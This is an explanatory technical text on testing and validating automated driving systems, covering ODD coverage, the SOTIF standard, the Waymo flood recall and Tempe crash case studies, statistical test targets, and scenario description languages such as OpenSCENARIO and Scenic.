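The ODD also includes the child without specifying how the car must respond to her. Shinde and colleagues point out this gap and fill it with what the industry calls a *competency*, a behaviour together with its conditions and the criteria for judging it. Their example is a lane change in rain at 105 km/h with a target gap of two seconds. A competency for the parked-car street might be to stop from 17 mph on dry asphalt without touching any child who emerges at least 10 m ahead.

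### Counting the combinations

The ISO draft requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the ODD to see how much of it they have covered. Suppose the ODD has ten attributes with five values each, like the five bands of rain. They form 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 9.8 million cells, without counting the movements of road users. At one minute of simulation per cell, a thousand computers would finish in about a week. But the child has a starting position, a speed and a moment when she sets off. Five such parameters, also with five values each, multiply the number of cells by 3,125, and the same computers would need 58 years. Shinde and colleagues cite research by Amersbach and Winner that found a persistent gap between the number of scenarios needed statistically and the number that anyone can compute. They mention combinatorial coverage as one of the more manageable substitutes.

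The simplest version is pairwise coverage, which requires every pair of values from any two attributes to appear together in at least one test, but not every full combination. Ten attributes with five values each can be paired in 45 ways, and each pairing has 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,125 pairs of values to cover. Each test sets all ten attributes and covers 45 of these pairs, so at least 25 tests are needed. In practice, a few dozen are enough.

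A smaller example shows what this saving costs. With two values for each of three attributes, there are eight combinations, but these four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Sun | Parked cars | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Yes | Adult |
| 2 | Low | No | Child |
| 3 | High | Yes | Child |
| 4 | High | No | Adult |

A car that fails only when a child emerges from behind parked cars against low sun would pass all four tests in the suite, because the suite includes low sun with parked cars, low sun with a child, and a child with parked cars, but never combines all three.

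The tester needs three-way coverage to catch that failure reliably. In general, *t*-way coverage guarantees that the tests include every combination of *t* values. With five values per attribute, this takes at least 5ᵗ tests, which is 125 for three-way coverage and 625 for four-way. A pairwise suite will contain some of these larger combinations by chance. With 50 tests for the ten attributes, it can include at most 40% of the 15,000 three-way combinations and 8% of the 131,250 four-way ones.

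Stopping at a small *t* is justified if most failures depend on only a few conditions at once. This is plausible for conventional software, in which a faulty branch usually tests two or three variables. There is less reason to expect it of a neural network, which combines thousands of pixel values to produce each output. A failure to detect a child could depend on the combination of the sun, the parked cars, her coat, her height and the wet road.

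Testing every cell would still leave gaps. Within the heavy-rain band, one test at 10 mm per hour reveals little about performance at 45 mm per hour. The cells also leave out earlier conditions, although a road can stay flooded after the rain has stopped. And a coverage percentage gives a cloudburst the same weight as a dry afternoon, so it cannot support the rate claim. Coverage is most useful for finding combinations that the test team has overlooked, and a high score is weak evidence of safety.

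### What the car must do at the edge

An ODD boundary protects people only if the car can act on it. Under the ISO draft, the system must monitor current conditions and compare them with the ODD early enough to act before it crosses the boundary. A car travelling at 40 mph on a wet road, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 m/s² (illustrative values), needs about 49 m to stop. If its sensors detect an excluded surface only 30 m ahead, the car will reach that surface before it can stop.

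When the car is about to leave its domain, it can continue in a degraded mode, for example at a lower speed. A Level 3 system can also ask the driver to take over. A driverless taxi has no driver, so if slowing down is not enough, it has to bring itself to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot continue.

"Minimal" is relative to the alternatives, and stopping can itself be dangerous. A car is fairly safe on the hard shoulder but may be hit from behind if it stops in a fast lane. A Waymo passenger told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that, during a storm in Atlanta in May 2026, her taxi first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety into a flooded church parking area. The planned stopping place must also meet the ODD's conditions, and in a flood the nearest kerb is often the lowest part of the road.

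The ISO draft therefore calls for tests inside the domain, across its boundary and outside it. A test outside the domain might check that the system does not switch on. For the illustrative ODD above, a test across the boundary would send the car towards increasingly deep water and record whether it stops before the depth reaches 5 cm.

### Conditions the car cannot sense or nobody named

Some limits are easy to monitor because the car can measure the time, its position and the light. Other limits are clearly defined but hard to detect from a moving car. The surface of a flooded road looks much the same whether the water is 5 cm or 50 cm deep. Khastgir notes that rain can vary within seconds and over tens of metres, so the average from a gauge or weather radar may be far below the rain falling on the car. The specification classifies snowfall by how far a person can see through it, which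 a car's sensors don't measure directly.

For conditions like these, developers rely on indirect signs. They can mark low-lying roads on the map, subscribe to weather alerts, or have control-centre staff withdraw cars from a district. These measures respond to things that usually accompany the condition, not to the condition itself, so cars avoid many dry roads, which costs money, and occasionally drive onto a flooded one that nobody warned about.

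A condition that nobody named is even harder to handle, because the monitor checks only the attributes on its list. If the list has no entry for smoke from a burning building, smoke cannot trigger an exit from the domain, even when the cameras record it clearly. The standards allow developers to add attributes, but someone has to think of them first. The car's remaining protection is a general response to anything unfamiliar, such as slowing down when its perception becomes uncertain. A later section takes up the statistical question of how often to expect unseen kinds of situation.

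### The San Antonio flood

On 20 April 2026, heavy rain fell on San Antonio, Texas, where Waymo had been operating since February. The airport recorded 4.42 inches, and two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. An empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Nobody was hurt, but the water swept the car into Salado Creek, according to Navarro and Clayton (2026) in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*.

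Khastgir's list had named both "flooded roadways" and "standing water" as conditions since 2020, and another empty Waymo car had become stranded in floodwater in San Antonio earlier the same month.

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The report defines the defect as the possibility that, on higher-speed roads, the car may slow but not stop when it detects a potentially untraversable flooded lane. The recall covers all 3,791 vehicles with the fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Waymo left the entry for the cause blank, so the public record does not explain why the software slowed the car instead of stopping it. The software may have factored in the danger of stopping in fast traffic.

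The failure was therefore mainly in the car's behaviour. The report does not state whether flooded roads were inside Waymo's ODD before that day, but this makes little difference to what the car should have done. If they were outside, the car should have treated the water as the edge of its domain and brought itself to a minimal risk condition. If they were inside, it should still have stopped short of water that might be too deep, or found another route. Sensing worked at least in part, although the word "potentially" suggests that the car could not tell how deep the water was.

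The domain was a contributing cause, because Waymo allowed its cars to use a 40 mph road on a day of flash flood warnings even though their software could not reliably stop for a flood. A developer could easily overlook this mismatch because the list of places a car may drive and the list of things it can do are separate documents. Shinde and colleagues' list of behaviours, for example, includes emergency braking and several kinds of turn but has no entry for a flooded lane.

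Waymo's first remedy nevertheless changed the domain. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude further conditions in which a car was more likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. This was a sensible emergency measure because Waymo could apply it to every car within hours, whereas new driving software needs development and testing. Waymo was still developing the final remedy three weeks later, when the regulator, NHTSA, acknowledged the recall in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

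In May, another Waymo car drove onto a flooded street in Atlanta, which exposed a weakness in the interim measure. The cars already had the new restrictions, but Claims Journal (2026) reported that this car reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued any alert about possible flash flooding. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that these alerts were only one of its inputs. It did not answer the newspaper's question about flooding unrelated to weather, such as from a burst water main. Weather-based restrictions cannot keep a car away from that kind of flooding, so the car has to recognise the water and stop. By 25 May, Waymo had suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

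Passengers in San Antonio could not ride again until September. By then Waymo had addressed the cars' behaviour as well as their operating domain. It had made its weather alerts respond faster and updated the software to detect floodwater better and adjust the car's route, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026).

On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, and this time the problem was cars stopping. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) described one car stopped in a flooded crosswalk while traffic drove around it, and another idling in the middle of a road with its passenger told to stay inside. Waymo suspended its service there until the weather improved.

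If driving into deep water is a hundred times as bad as stopping needlessly (an illustrative ratio), a car should stop whenever the probability that the water ahead is too deep exceeds about 1%. In a storm, a car that cannot judge depth may face a probability that high at every large puddle, and so may every other car in the fleet at the same time. Raising the threshold would leave fewer cars blocking the streets but send more into floods, so reducing both errors requires a better estimate of depth.

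Suspending service avoids the choice only while the storm lasts. In Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, called a pause the responsible short-term course but argued that a robotaxi service has to work in bad weather eventually, because the rest of the world does. Developers therefore have a strong reason to widen a domain again after narrowing it, as Waymo also did with freeways before withdrawing from them a second time. Each time they widen it, the assessor needs new evidence about the restored conditions.

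## Finding hazards that are not malfunctions: the SOTIF standard

A car can detect deep water, slow down and still drive into it, even with no fault in its sensors or computer. ISO 26262 deals with faults in vehicle electronics, such as a failed chip or a programming error that makes the brakes ignore a command. Engineers who follow it work out how malfunctions could hurt someone and design the system to prevent or contain them. They assume that the car is safe when everything works as intended. That is reasonable for an airbag, because engineers have well-established ways to design and test one, but not for a car that has to recognise a child.

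ISO 21448, a separate standard on the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), covers the remaining risk (ISO, 2022). SOTIF is the absence of unreasonable risk from shortcomings in the design or abilities of a system that is working as built. The standard applies to emergency braking systems and to driving automation from Level 1 to Level 5. It excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse, and assumes that the developer has dealt with faults under ISO 26262.

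### From a limitation to an injury

ISO calls such a shortcoming a *functional insufficiency*. It may lie in the specification, as when developers never accounted for an uncommon road sign, or in performance, as when a sensor's range is too short. An insufficiency can go unnoticed for years because it leads to hazardous behaviour only under a *triggering condition*, a specific circumstance in a scenario. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes hard. The system's limited accuracy is the insufficiency, and whatever made the sign look like a vehicle is the triggering condition. Even then, an injury occurs only if someone is in danger and nobody regains control in time, so braking hard on an empty road usually hurts no one.

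The child between parked cars can expose both kinds of insufficiency (all numbers are illustrative). Suppose the specification allows 25 mph whenever the lane ahead is clear. That rule is incomplete because it doesn't account for what the parked cars may hide. The triggering condition is a child who steps out within the car's stopping distance of 14.5 m. The developer lowers the limit to 17 mph beside parked cars, which cuts the stopping distance to about 8 m.

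Now suppose tests show that the car needs a full second to react, instead of half a second, when the child has low sun behind her and a parked car hides her legs. The slower reaction is a performance insufficiency, and the sun and the partial concealment together form the triggering condition. At 17 mph the car needs 11.7 m to stop, so it hits a child who appears 10 m ahead at about 11 mph. The developer could lower the limit to 15 mph when the sun is low, which would let the car stop just in time. Alternatively, the car could brake for any object that moves into its path, before identifying it. That would also help with objects nobody had thought of, but the car would sometimes brake for a plastic bag and might be hit from behind. The developer therefore has to analyse the modified car again from the start.

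### The procedure and the four areas

The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developer knows about them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The developer has considered the scenario, and the car copes | The developer knows that the car may cause harm |
| **Unknown** | Nobody has considered the scenario, but the car would cope | Nobody has considered the scenario, and the car may cause harm |

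The aim is to shrink both hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, summarise the standard's nine working clauses. Each has a different effect on the four areas:

| Activity (clause) | What the developer does | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| Specify the function (5) | States what the car should do, where, and with what equipment | Nothing, but the specification determines which scenarios matter |
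| Identify hazards (6) | Lists dangerous behaviours and sets acceptance criteria | Nothing, but the criteria define how much risk may remain |
| Find insufficiencies and triggering conditions (7) | Analyses how sensors, algorithms and users could cause those behaviours | Scenarios from unknown to known |
| Modify (8) | Improves a component or restricts the function | Known scenarios from hazardous to not hazardous |
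| Plan the tests (9) | Chooses methods and validation targets | Nothing |
| Test known scenarios (10) | Tests the sensors, the planner and the whole car | Nothing if the car behaves as expected; a failure moves a known scenario to hazardous |
| Evaluate unknown scenarios (11) | Explores real traffic and runs long fleet tests | Scenarios from unknown to known, with an estimate of the risk in the rest |
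| Argue for release (12) | Reviews the evidence and recommends for or against release | Nothing |
| Monitor (13) | Watches the cars in service | Scenarios from unknown to known, sometimes after someone is hurt |

Finding a hazardous scenario makes the child safer only once the developer changes the car or keeps it off her street. A change can also affect scenarios that nobody has considered. For example, making the car brake for any moving object may make some unknown hazardous scenarios safe but cause rear-end collisions in others that were harmless. The developer doesn't see either effect directly, which is one reason to repeat the analysis after each change.

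In the hazard step, the developer may drop a dangerous behaviour from the analysis only if each of its possible consequences is either harmless or generally controllable. Fewer behaviours can be dropped for an empty taxi, because it has no driver to regain control.

Calling a scenario "known" can also mislead, because a developer may know the type of scenario without knowing how the car handles every version of it. In *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025) turned a hazard analysis into simulated tests, including one in which a child runs out from between vehicles. They varied five parameters, among them the speeds of the car and the pedestrian, and divided each into five to nine values. After more than 1,000 tests, they reported 100% coverage of the parameter space because every value of every parameter had appeared at least once. Nine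 well-chosen tests could have achieved the same coverage, since no parameter had more than nine values. A thousand tests can include at most 7% of the 15,120 possible combinations. They also reported testing 87% of the combinations they had identified as critical, which is more informative but depends on having identified the right ones.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. A test operator sat behind the wheel. The detailed public account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before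 impact, when she was about 350 feet away, but never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along that lane |
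| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along that lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal assigned by class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that the woman was moving sideways. Classifying her correctly might not have been enough, because the software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians outside crosswalks. It could predict such a crossing only from the movement of someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian.

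The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and it expected the operator to step in. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking could not prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to under 20 mph, although the software also limited how abruptly braking could build up.

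In SOTIF terms, the unstable classification was a performance insufficiency. The discarded positions, the missing goal and the delayed braking were insufficiencies of specification. The triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk, and several insufficiencies had to combine to produce the crash. ISO acknowledges that such design choices could be treated as systematic faults under ISO 26262, but says that ISO 26262 is meant to find deviations from the intended function. In Tempe, the prediction and braking logic did what Uber had designed it to do, so checking it against its design would not have revealed the problem.

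Uber already knew of the broad scenario. It trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they met them routinely. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated. The crash therefore points more to a failure to analyse a known kind of situation and modify the car for it than to a failure to imagine it. Uber could not have followed the SOTIF standard at the time, because ISO did not publish the first version, a preliminary specification, until 2019.

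The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. The SOTIF standard also covers a driver's failure to supervise, which it classes as *indirect misuse* because it removes the chance to correct the hazardous behaviour but does not trigger it. A developer has to consider foreseeable misuse. Uber had a camera pointed at its operators but rarely reviewed the video.

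After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's previous positions when its class changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and removed the braking delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. This is good evidence that the changes moved this scenario out of the hazardous area, but it comes from Uber's own simulation of a single case. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

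### From acceptable risk to test distance

Uber was right to worry about false alarms, since unnecessary braking can also cause crashes. The standard uses unnecessary braking to show how a developer turns an *acceptance criterion*, the residual risk judged tolerable, into a *validation target*, the amount of test evidence needed to show that the car meets the criterion. Betschinske and colleagues set out the derivation for an automatic emergency braking system. The numbers below are illustrative.

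1. **Choose a benchmark.** The system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. This is cautious, since most needless braking causes no collision.
2. **Calculate the human rate.** If drivers cover 1 trillion miles a year and cause 1 million rear-end collisions, they have one per million miles.
3. **Add a safety factor.** With a factor of 2, the acceptance criterion, *A*, is one needless braking event per 2 million miles.
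4. **Choose a confidence level.** At 95%, the chance *α* that a car exactly at the limit passes by luck is 0.05.
5. **Calculate the distance.** The failure-free formula from the section on road miles gives *τ* = −ln(*α*) / *A*, or about 6 million miles without a needless braking event.

If the system brakes needlessly during the test, it fails. The developer can't keep driving until the record looks better, because that would give a bad system extra chances to pass.

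The target distance rises to 9.2 million miles at 99% confidence and falls to 2 million at 63%, where a car exactly at the limit would pass 37% of the time. Betschinske and colleagues report that the standard's example uses 67% and that moving to 99% multiplies the distance by 4.6. That factor is correct for a move from 63%; from 67%, the factor would be about 4.2.

### Shortening the test

Betschinske and colleagues assess ten ways to reduce the test driving required. The largest savings come from counting a more frequent event instead of a rare one. Suppose another vehicle is following closely in 20% of needless braking events, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 10% of those cases, and half of those collisions are serious enough to count. Then 1% of needless braking events cause such a collision. The developer can allow one event per 20,000 miles instead of one per 2 million, and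 the required test distance falls from 6 million miles to 60,000.

This hundredfold reduction in testing depends on the three percentages, which the method treats as exact although they are estimates. If following drivers actually fail to react in time in 30% of cases, the test should have been three times as long. The calculation also assumes that no other behaviour of the car contributes to the same harm, and that the percentages do not depend on the system. A car that brakes needlessly mostly in dense traffic would violate the second assumption.

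A developer can also split the rate of hazardous behaviour into how often a situation occurs and how often the car fails in it. For example, if the car may miss one emerging child per 10 million miles, and children step out in front of it at most once per 10,000 miles, it may miss at most one child in 1,000. Testing the overall rate directly on the road would take 30 million miles at 95% confidence. For the divided test, the developer can require 97.5% confidence in each part, so that the two allowances for error add up to 5%. The car must then encounter about 3,700 emerging children without missing one. But waiting for that many children to step out in ordinary traffic would take 37 million miles. The divided test therefore reduces driving only if the developer stages the encounters or replays recordings, and the staged or recorded children have to be as hard to detect as those in ordinary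 traffic. Betschinske and colleagues identify a similar gap. Developers who reuse recordings from an earlier system have to show that the old data still give a valid estimate for the new one.

Redundant sensors could also greatly reduce the testing needed if their errors were independent. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss one child in 1,000, independent errors would mean that both miss only one in a million. The developer could then test each sensor over a few thousand encounters instead of testing the pair over 3 million. But both sensors need a line of sight, so a parked van can hide a child from both. If that happens in just one encounter in 10,000, the pair misses children at least a hundred times as often as calculated.

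Changing the statistics helps less. Jeffreys' prior, a common Bayesian starting assumption, reduces the 6 million miles to about 3.8 million, but only because it gives more weight to very low failure rates before any driving. Betschinske and colleagues recommend a flat prior until the field agrees on how to include earlier knowledge. Sequential testing, in which the developer checks the results continuously, allows a test to validly stop early or continue after a failure. However, it shortens the minimum distance at 99% confidence only if the developer accepts a risk of about 92% that a good enough car will fail the test.

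They conclude overall that several methods have potential, but all have gaps or other substantial weaknesses, and none can fully replace driving in real traffic. The supplier Continental funded the work and would benefit from shorter tests, which makes this caution more credible.

### How much evidence about the unknown is enough?

The standard requires developers to show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criterion, but it does not specify how much evidence is enough. It sets a minimum safety factor of 1 but no minimum confidence level, so two developers with identical braking systems could choose targets of 2 million and 9.2 million miles and both claim to follow the standard. Betschinske and colleagues find no broad agreement on how much testing is needed.

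The argument against a fixed validation target is that any number would be arbitrary, because a parking system and a driverless taxi face different dangers. A million miles would be excessive for the first and far too little for the second. ISO notes that validation targets depend on the market and the operating scenarios, and gives a number of parking manoeuvres as one possible unit.

This is a good reason not to fix a distance, but a weaker reason to leave the confidence level open. A 37% chance of passing a car that is exactly at the limit means the same for a parking system as for a taxi. A standard could set minimum confidence levels according to the severity of the harm and still let the distance follow from each system's acceptance criterion. For driverless cars, the resulting distances might be impossible to drive before release. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of another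 ISO document that suggests about as much road testing for Level 3 systems as for current Level 2 systems. That amount is feasible, but it is based on existing practice rather than on the risk. ISO marked the SOTIF standard for revision in October 2025, which gives it a chance to address the question.

A minimum confidence level would still not determine where the miles should be driven. The formula assumes that the test routes sufficiently cover the relevant scenarios, including unknown ones. To check this, an assessor needs to know which situations the test contained, in enough detail to compare them with those on the streets where the car will drive. A later section discusses how to estimate what the routes have missed.

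## Describing scenarios so that a machine can run them

"A child steps out between parked cars" is clear to a person, but a simulator can't run it without the child's starting position, her speed and when she starts moving. Engineers therefore describe the same scenario at several levels of detail.

### From a sentence to a test case

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposed describing scenarios at three levels because experts who analyse hazards need natural language, while test software needs exact values in a machine-readable format.

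A *functional scenario* describes the situation in words, using an agreed vocabulary. A *logical scenario* replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range. It can also include probability distributions for the parameters and conditions that link them. A *concrete scenario* fixes every parameter at one value, and only this version can run. For the running example, with illustrative numbers:

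| Functional | Logical | Concrete |
|---|---|---|
| A car drives along a street with parked cars | Speed 15 to 25 mph | 25 mph |
| A child comes into view between two of them | 5 to 30 m ahead of the car | 10 m |
| She crosses in front of the car | Pace 0.5 to 4 m/s | 2 m/s |

The parameters interact. Suppose the child is 1 m from the car's path when she comes into view, and the path is 2 m wide. With the reaction time and braking used so far, a car that starts at 25 mph reaches her position 0.96 seconds later. If she moves at 2 m/s, she is then in the middle of the path, and the car hits her at nearly 18 mph. Below about 1 m/s she has not yet reached the path, although she may walk into the car's side, and above about 3 m/s she has already crossed it. A tester who tried only a slow walk and a sprint would record no frontal collision.

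Translating a scenario from words into parameters loses some of its meaning. The functional scenario covers a child who hesitates halfway or turns back for a ball, but the logical scenario can't represent her because it has only one constant pace. The parameter ranges also exclude cases. In their simulated tests, Chandra Shekar and Arab vary the pedestrian's speed from 0.5 to 2.5 m/s and the initial distance from 10 to 50 m. The top speed is a jog, so the tests include no sprinting child. They also include no child who starts closer than 10 m.

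Continuous ranges contain infinitely many concrete scenarios, so the tester has to select some. Menzel and colleagues mention choosing boundary values and combinations of representative values, but note that these methods do not show how much coverage is enough. The next section covers automated search within the ranges.

According to *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020), a *test case* is a scenario with pass/fail criteria, so a concrete scenario alone is not yet a test.

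### Six layers of a street

A tester also needs a systematic way to decide what belongs in the description. German researchers in the PEGASUS project developed a six-layer model for motorways, which Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*, extended to cities:

| Layer | Contents | On the child's street |
|---|---|---|
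| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Road layout, surface, markings, signs | Two lanes, parking spaces, a 25 mph sign |
| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, vegetation, street lamps | Houses and a hedge |
| 3. Temporary modifications of layers 1 and 2 | Roadworks, covered markings | None |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Anything that moves or could move | The child, the test car, the parked cars |
| 5. Environmental conditions | Weather, light, wet or icy roads | Low sun, dry asphalt |
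| 6. Digital information | Traffic-light states, messages between vehicles | None |

Parked cars belong in layer 4 because they could drive away. A tree is in layer 2 while it stands, layer 4 while it falls and layer 3 once it lies across the road.

Separating the layers lets engineers reuse parts of a description. They can keep the street in layers 1 and 2 and change the traffic, or test a planner without the buildings and weather that a perception test would need. Layers 1 to 3 stay fixed during a scenario, and anything that changes over time belongs in layer 4 or above. The model contains only what an observer could see or measure, so it leaves out people's goals and how the car ought to behave.

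It also leaves out that the child is hidden, which is the most important fact about this street. Whether she is hidden depends on the observer, and Scholtes and colleagues restrict the model to facts that are the same for every observer. A tester can calculate the line of sight from the positions and heights of the objects in layer 4. But someone who uses the layers as a checklist could include parked cars and children without placing a child behind a car.

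Scholtes and colleagues wrote their version of the layer model partly because earlier authors had moved items between layers and renamed them. Versions still differed in 2026, when Shinde and colleagues used the PEGASUS name for one with traffic control and traffic laws in layer 2, whereas Scholtes and colleagues put signs and traffic lights in layer 1. Two companies that exchange scenarios "by layer" therefore need to check which version each uses.

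### Two standard languages

Most shared scenario files follow a standard from ASAM, an industry association for automation and measurement. It maintains two languages under the name OpenSCENARIO. ASAM (2026) released version 1.4.0 of OpenSCENARIO XML on 19 May and version 2.2.0 of OpenSCENARIO DSL (domain-specific language) on 19 March.

The tester writes a storyboard of triggers and actions in XML. In the example, the trigger might be "the test car is 10 m from the child" and the action "the child walks across at 2 m/s". The numbers can vary while the sequence stays fixed. ASAM's *Parameter value distribution file* describes a separate file that either steps through ranges or draws values from probability distributions. With three car speeds, six distances and eight walking speeds, the stepping method produces 144 concrete scenarios.

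The choice of trigger can affect the result. If the child appears when the car is 10 m away, a car at 17 mph stops in 8 m. If she instead appears 0.9 seconds before the car would reach her, the distance is still 10 m at 25 mph but only 6.8 m at 17 mph, and the slower car hits her at about 9 mph. The second trigger removes much of the benefit of slowing down, although both files describe "a child who steps out just ahead of the car".

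The DSL lets a tester state what should happen and leave the rest open. For example, a tester can require a street with parked cars and a speed within a range, without choosing the street or the speed. Examples in ASAM's *Parameter distributions* use the keyword `keep` for such constraints, as in `keep(v2_start_speed in range(5, 60, 5))`. Software then finds concrete scenarios that satisfy the constraints. The tester can reuse the file on many maps. The file can also include checks and coverage measures, whereas XML scenarios may rely on an external test specification.

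This freedom makes the results harder to compare. Two tools can choose different streets and speeds from the same DSL file and still satisfy its constraints. An assessor therefore needs a record of the concrete scenarios that ran, as well as the file. Even a fully specified XML file does not guarantee the same outcome. ASAM warns that different simulators will not necessarily give the same results.

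The DSL is more concise than XML but harder to run. In *Compiling OpenSCENARIO 2.1 for Scenario-Based Testing in CARLA*, Gamage and Gamage (2026) estimate that a scenario takes 20 to 50 lines in the DSL and 150 to 300 in XML. However, they describe XML as widely supported and support for the DSL as limited. Existing tools for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, produced syntax errors when they read the standard's own library files. Gamage and Gamage wrote a compiler to fix this and demonstrated it on a scenario in which a truck overtakes the test car, cuts in and brakes. Their compiler handles version 2.1, one release behind the current standard.

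### The example as a probabilistic program

The DSL constraints define which scenarios are allowed, but not how likely each one is. ASAM notes that the language has no built-in distribution function for parameter values, so testers who want one must connect external code. Scenic, a research language by Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), has probability distributions built in. A Scenic program defines a distribution over *scenes*, which are arrangements of objects at one moment, and over how those objects then behave. Each run draws one concrete scenario from that distribution.

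Here is the child's street in Scenic-style code, with distances in metres and speeds in metres per second. It assumes a straight road, and the values are illustrative:

```
 1  model scenic.domains.driving.model
 2  behavior StepOut(start, pace):
 3      while (distance from self to ego) > start:
 4          wait
 5      take SetWalkingDirectionAction(self.heading), SetWalkingSpeedAction(pace)
 6  ego = new Car with behavior FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=Range(6.7, 11.2))
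 7  parked = new Car offset by (2.5, 60)
 8  child = new Pedestrian offset by (2.5, 63), facing 90 deg relative to ego.heading,
 9      with behavior StepOut(Range(10, 35), Range(0.5, 4))
10  require not (ego can see child)
11  terminate after 20 seconds
```

- Line 1 loads Scenic's definitions of roads, cars and pedestrians.
- Line 2 names the child's behaviour and its two inputs. Lines 3 and 4 make her wait until the test car, `ego`, is close enough. Line 5 sends her across the road at the chosen pace.
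- Line 6 puts the test car at a random point on a road and gives it a target speed between 15 and 25 mph. The lane-following behaviour is a stand-in for the ADS, which would drive in a real test.
- Line 7 parks a car 2.5 m to the right and 60 m ahead.
- Line 8 places the child just beyond the parked car, facing the road. Line 9 draws her trigger distance and pace.
- Line 10 rejects any starting scene in which the test car can already see her.
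- Line 11 ends the run.

This program has a parameter for the trigger distance but not for the distance at which the child comes into view. She starts about 1 m behind the outer edge of the parked car, so at 2 m/s she takes half a second to emerge, and a car at 25 mph covers 5.6 m in that time. For her to appear 10 m ahead, the trigger distance must be nearly 16 m, or more if she walks slowly. A tester who samples trigger distances evenly will therefore not get an even spread of sighting distances.

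`Range` makes every value in an interval equally likely. If a child's speed ranges from 0.5 to 4 m/s, one run in seven will have the child moving at 2 to 2.5 m/s, because that band is one-seventh of the interval. The share of real children who move at that speed may differ. A tester can replace the range with a distribution learned from real data, and must do so before using the share of failed runs to estimate a crash rate.

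According to Scenic's *Dynamic Scenarios*, the program rejects a simulation that violates a `require` condition and draws another. The word can mislead a newcomer, because a requirement in a test specification is something the car must satisfy. A tester who wrote "require that the car never hits the child" would discard every simulation with a collision, so they have to check the car's behaviour separately.

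Fremont and colleagues improved a neural network for detecting cars by controlling the distribution of its training images. The network had been trained on images from random driving in a video game, and it did much worse when one car partly overlapped another in the image. They generated more such images in Scenic and used them to replace part of the training set, without making the set larger. The retrained network did much better on overlapping cars and no worse on the original test images. The experiment used synthetic images of cars, so it does not show that the same remedy works for a child half hidden by a parked car.

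### Where scenarios come from

In all three languages, the tester decides which scenarios to write. Experts can draw them from a hazard analysis before a car has driven at all, and can include events that have never happened. But experts work from experience and imagination, and may think of a situation yet miss the detail that makes the software fail. Uber's staff expected jaywalkers, but the company's software still handled people outside crosswalks inadequately.

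Police crash records supply situations that have hurt people, but they omit near misses and unreported crashes. They also describe the mistakes of human drivers, so they include many cases of drunk driving but few of the mistakes an automated vehicle might make, such as stopping in the road because a puddle might be deep.

Fleet logs include near misses and ordinary driving, with speeds and distances already measured. But they contain few severe events and cover only the places where the fleet has driven. A search of the log's list of detected objects will also miss a child the car failed to detect, even if she is visible in the raw video. When a log is replayed, a recorded child follows the same path however the new software drives, whereas a real child might stop when she saw the car slow down.

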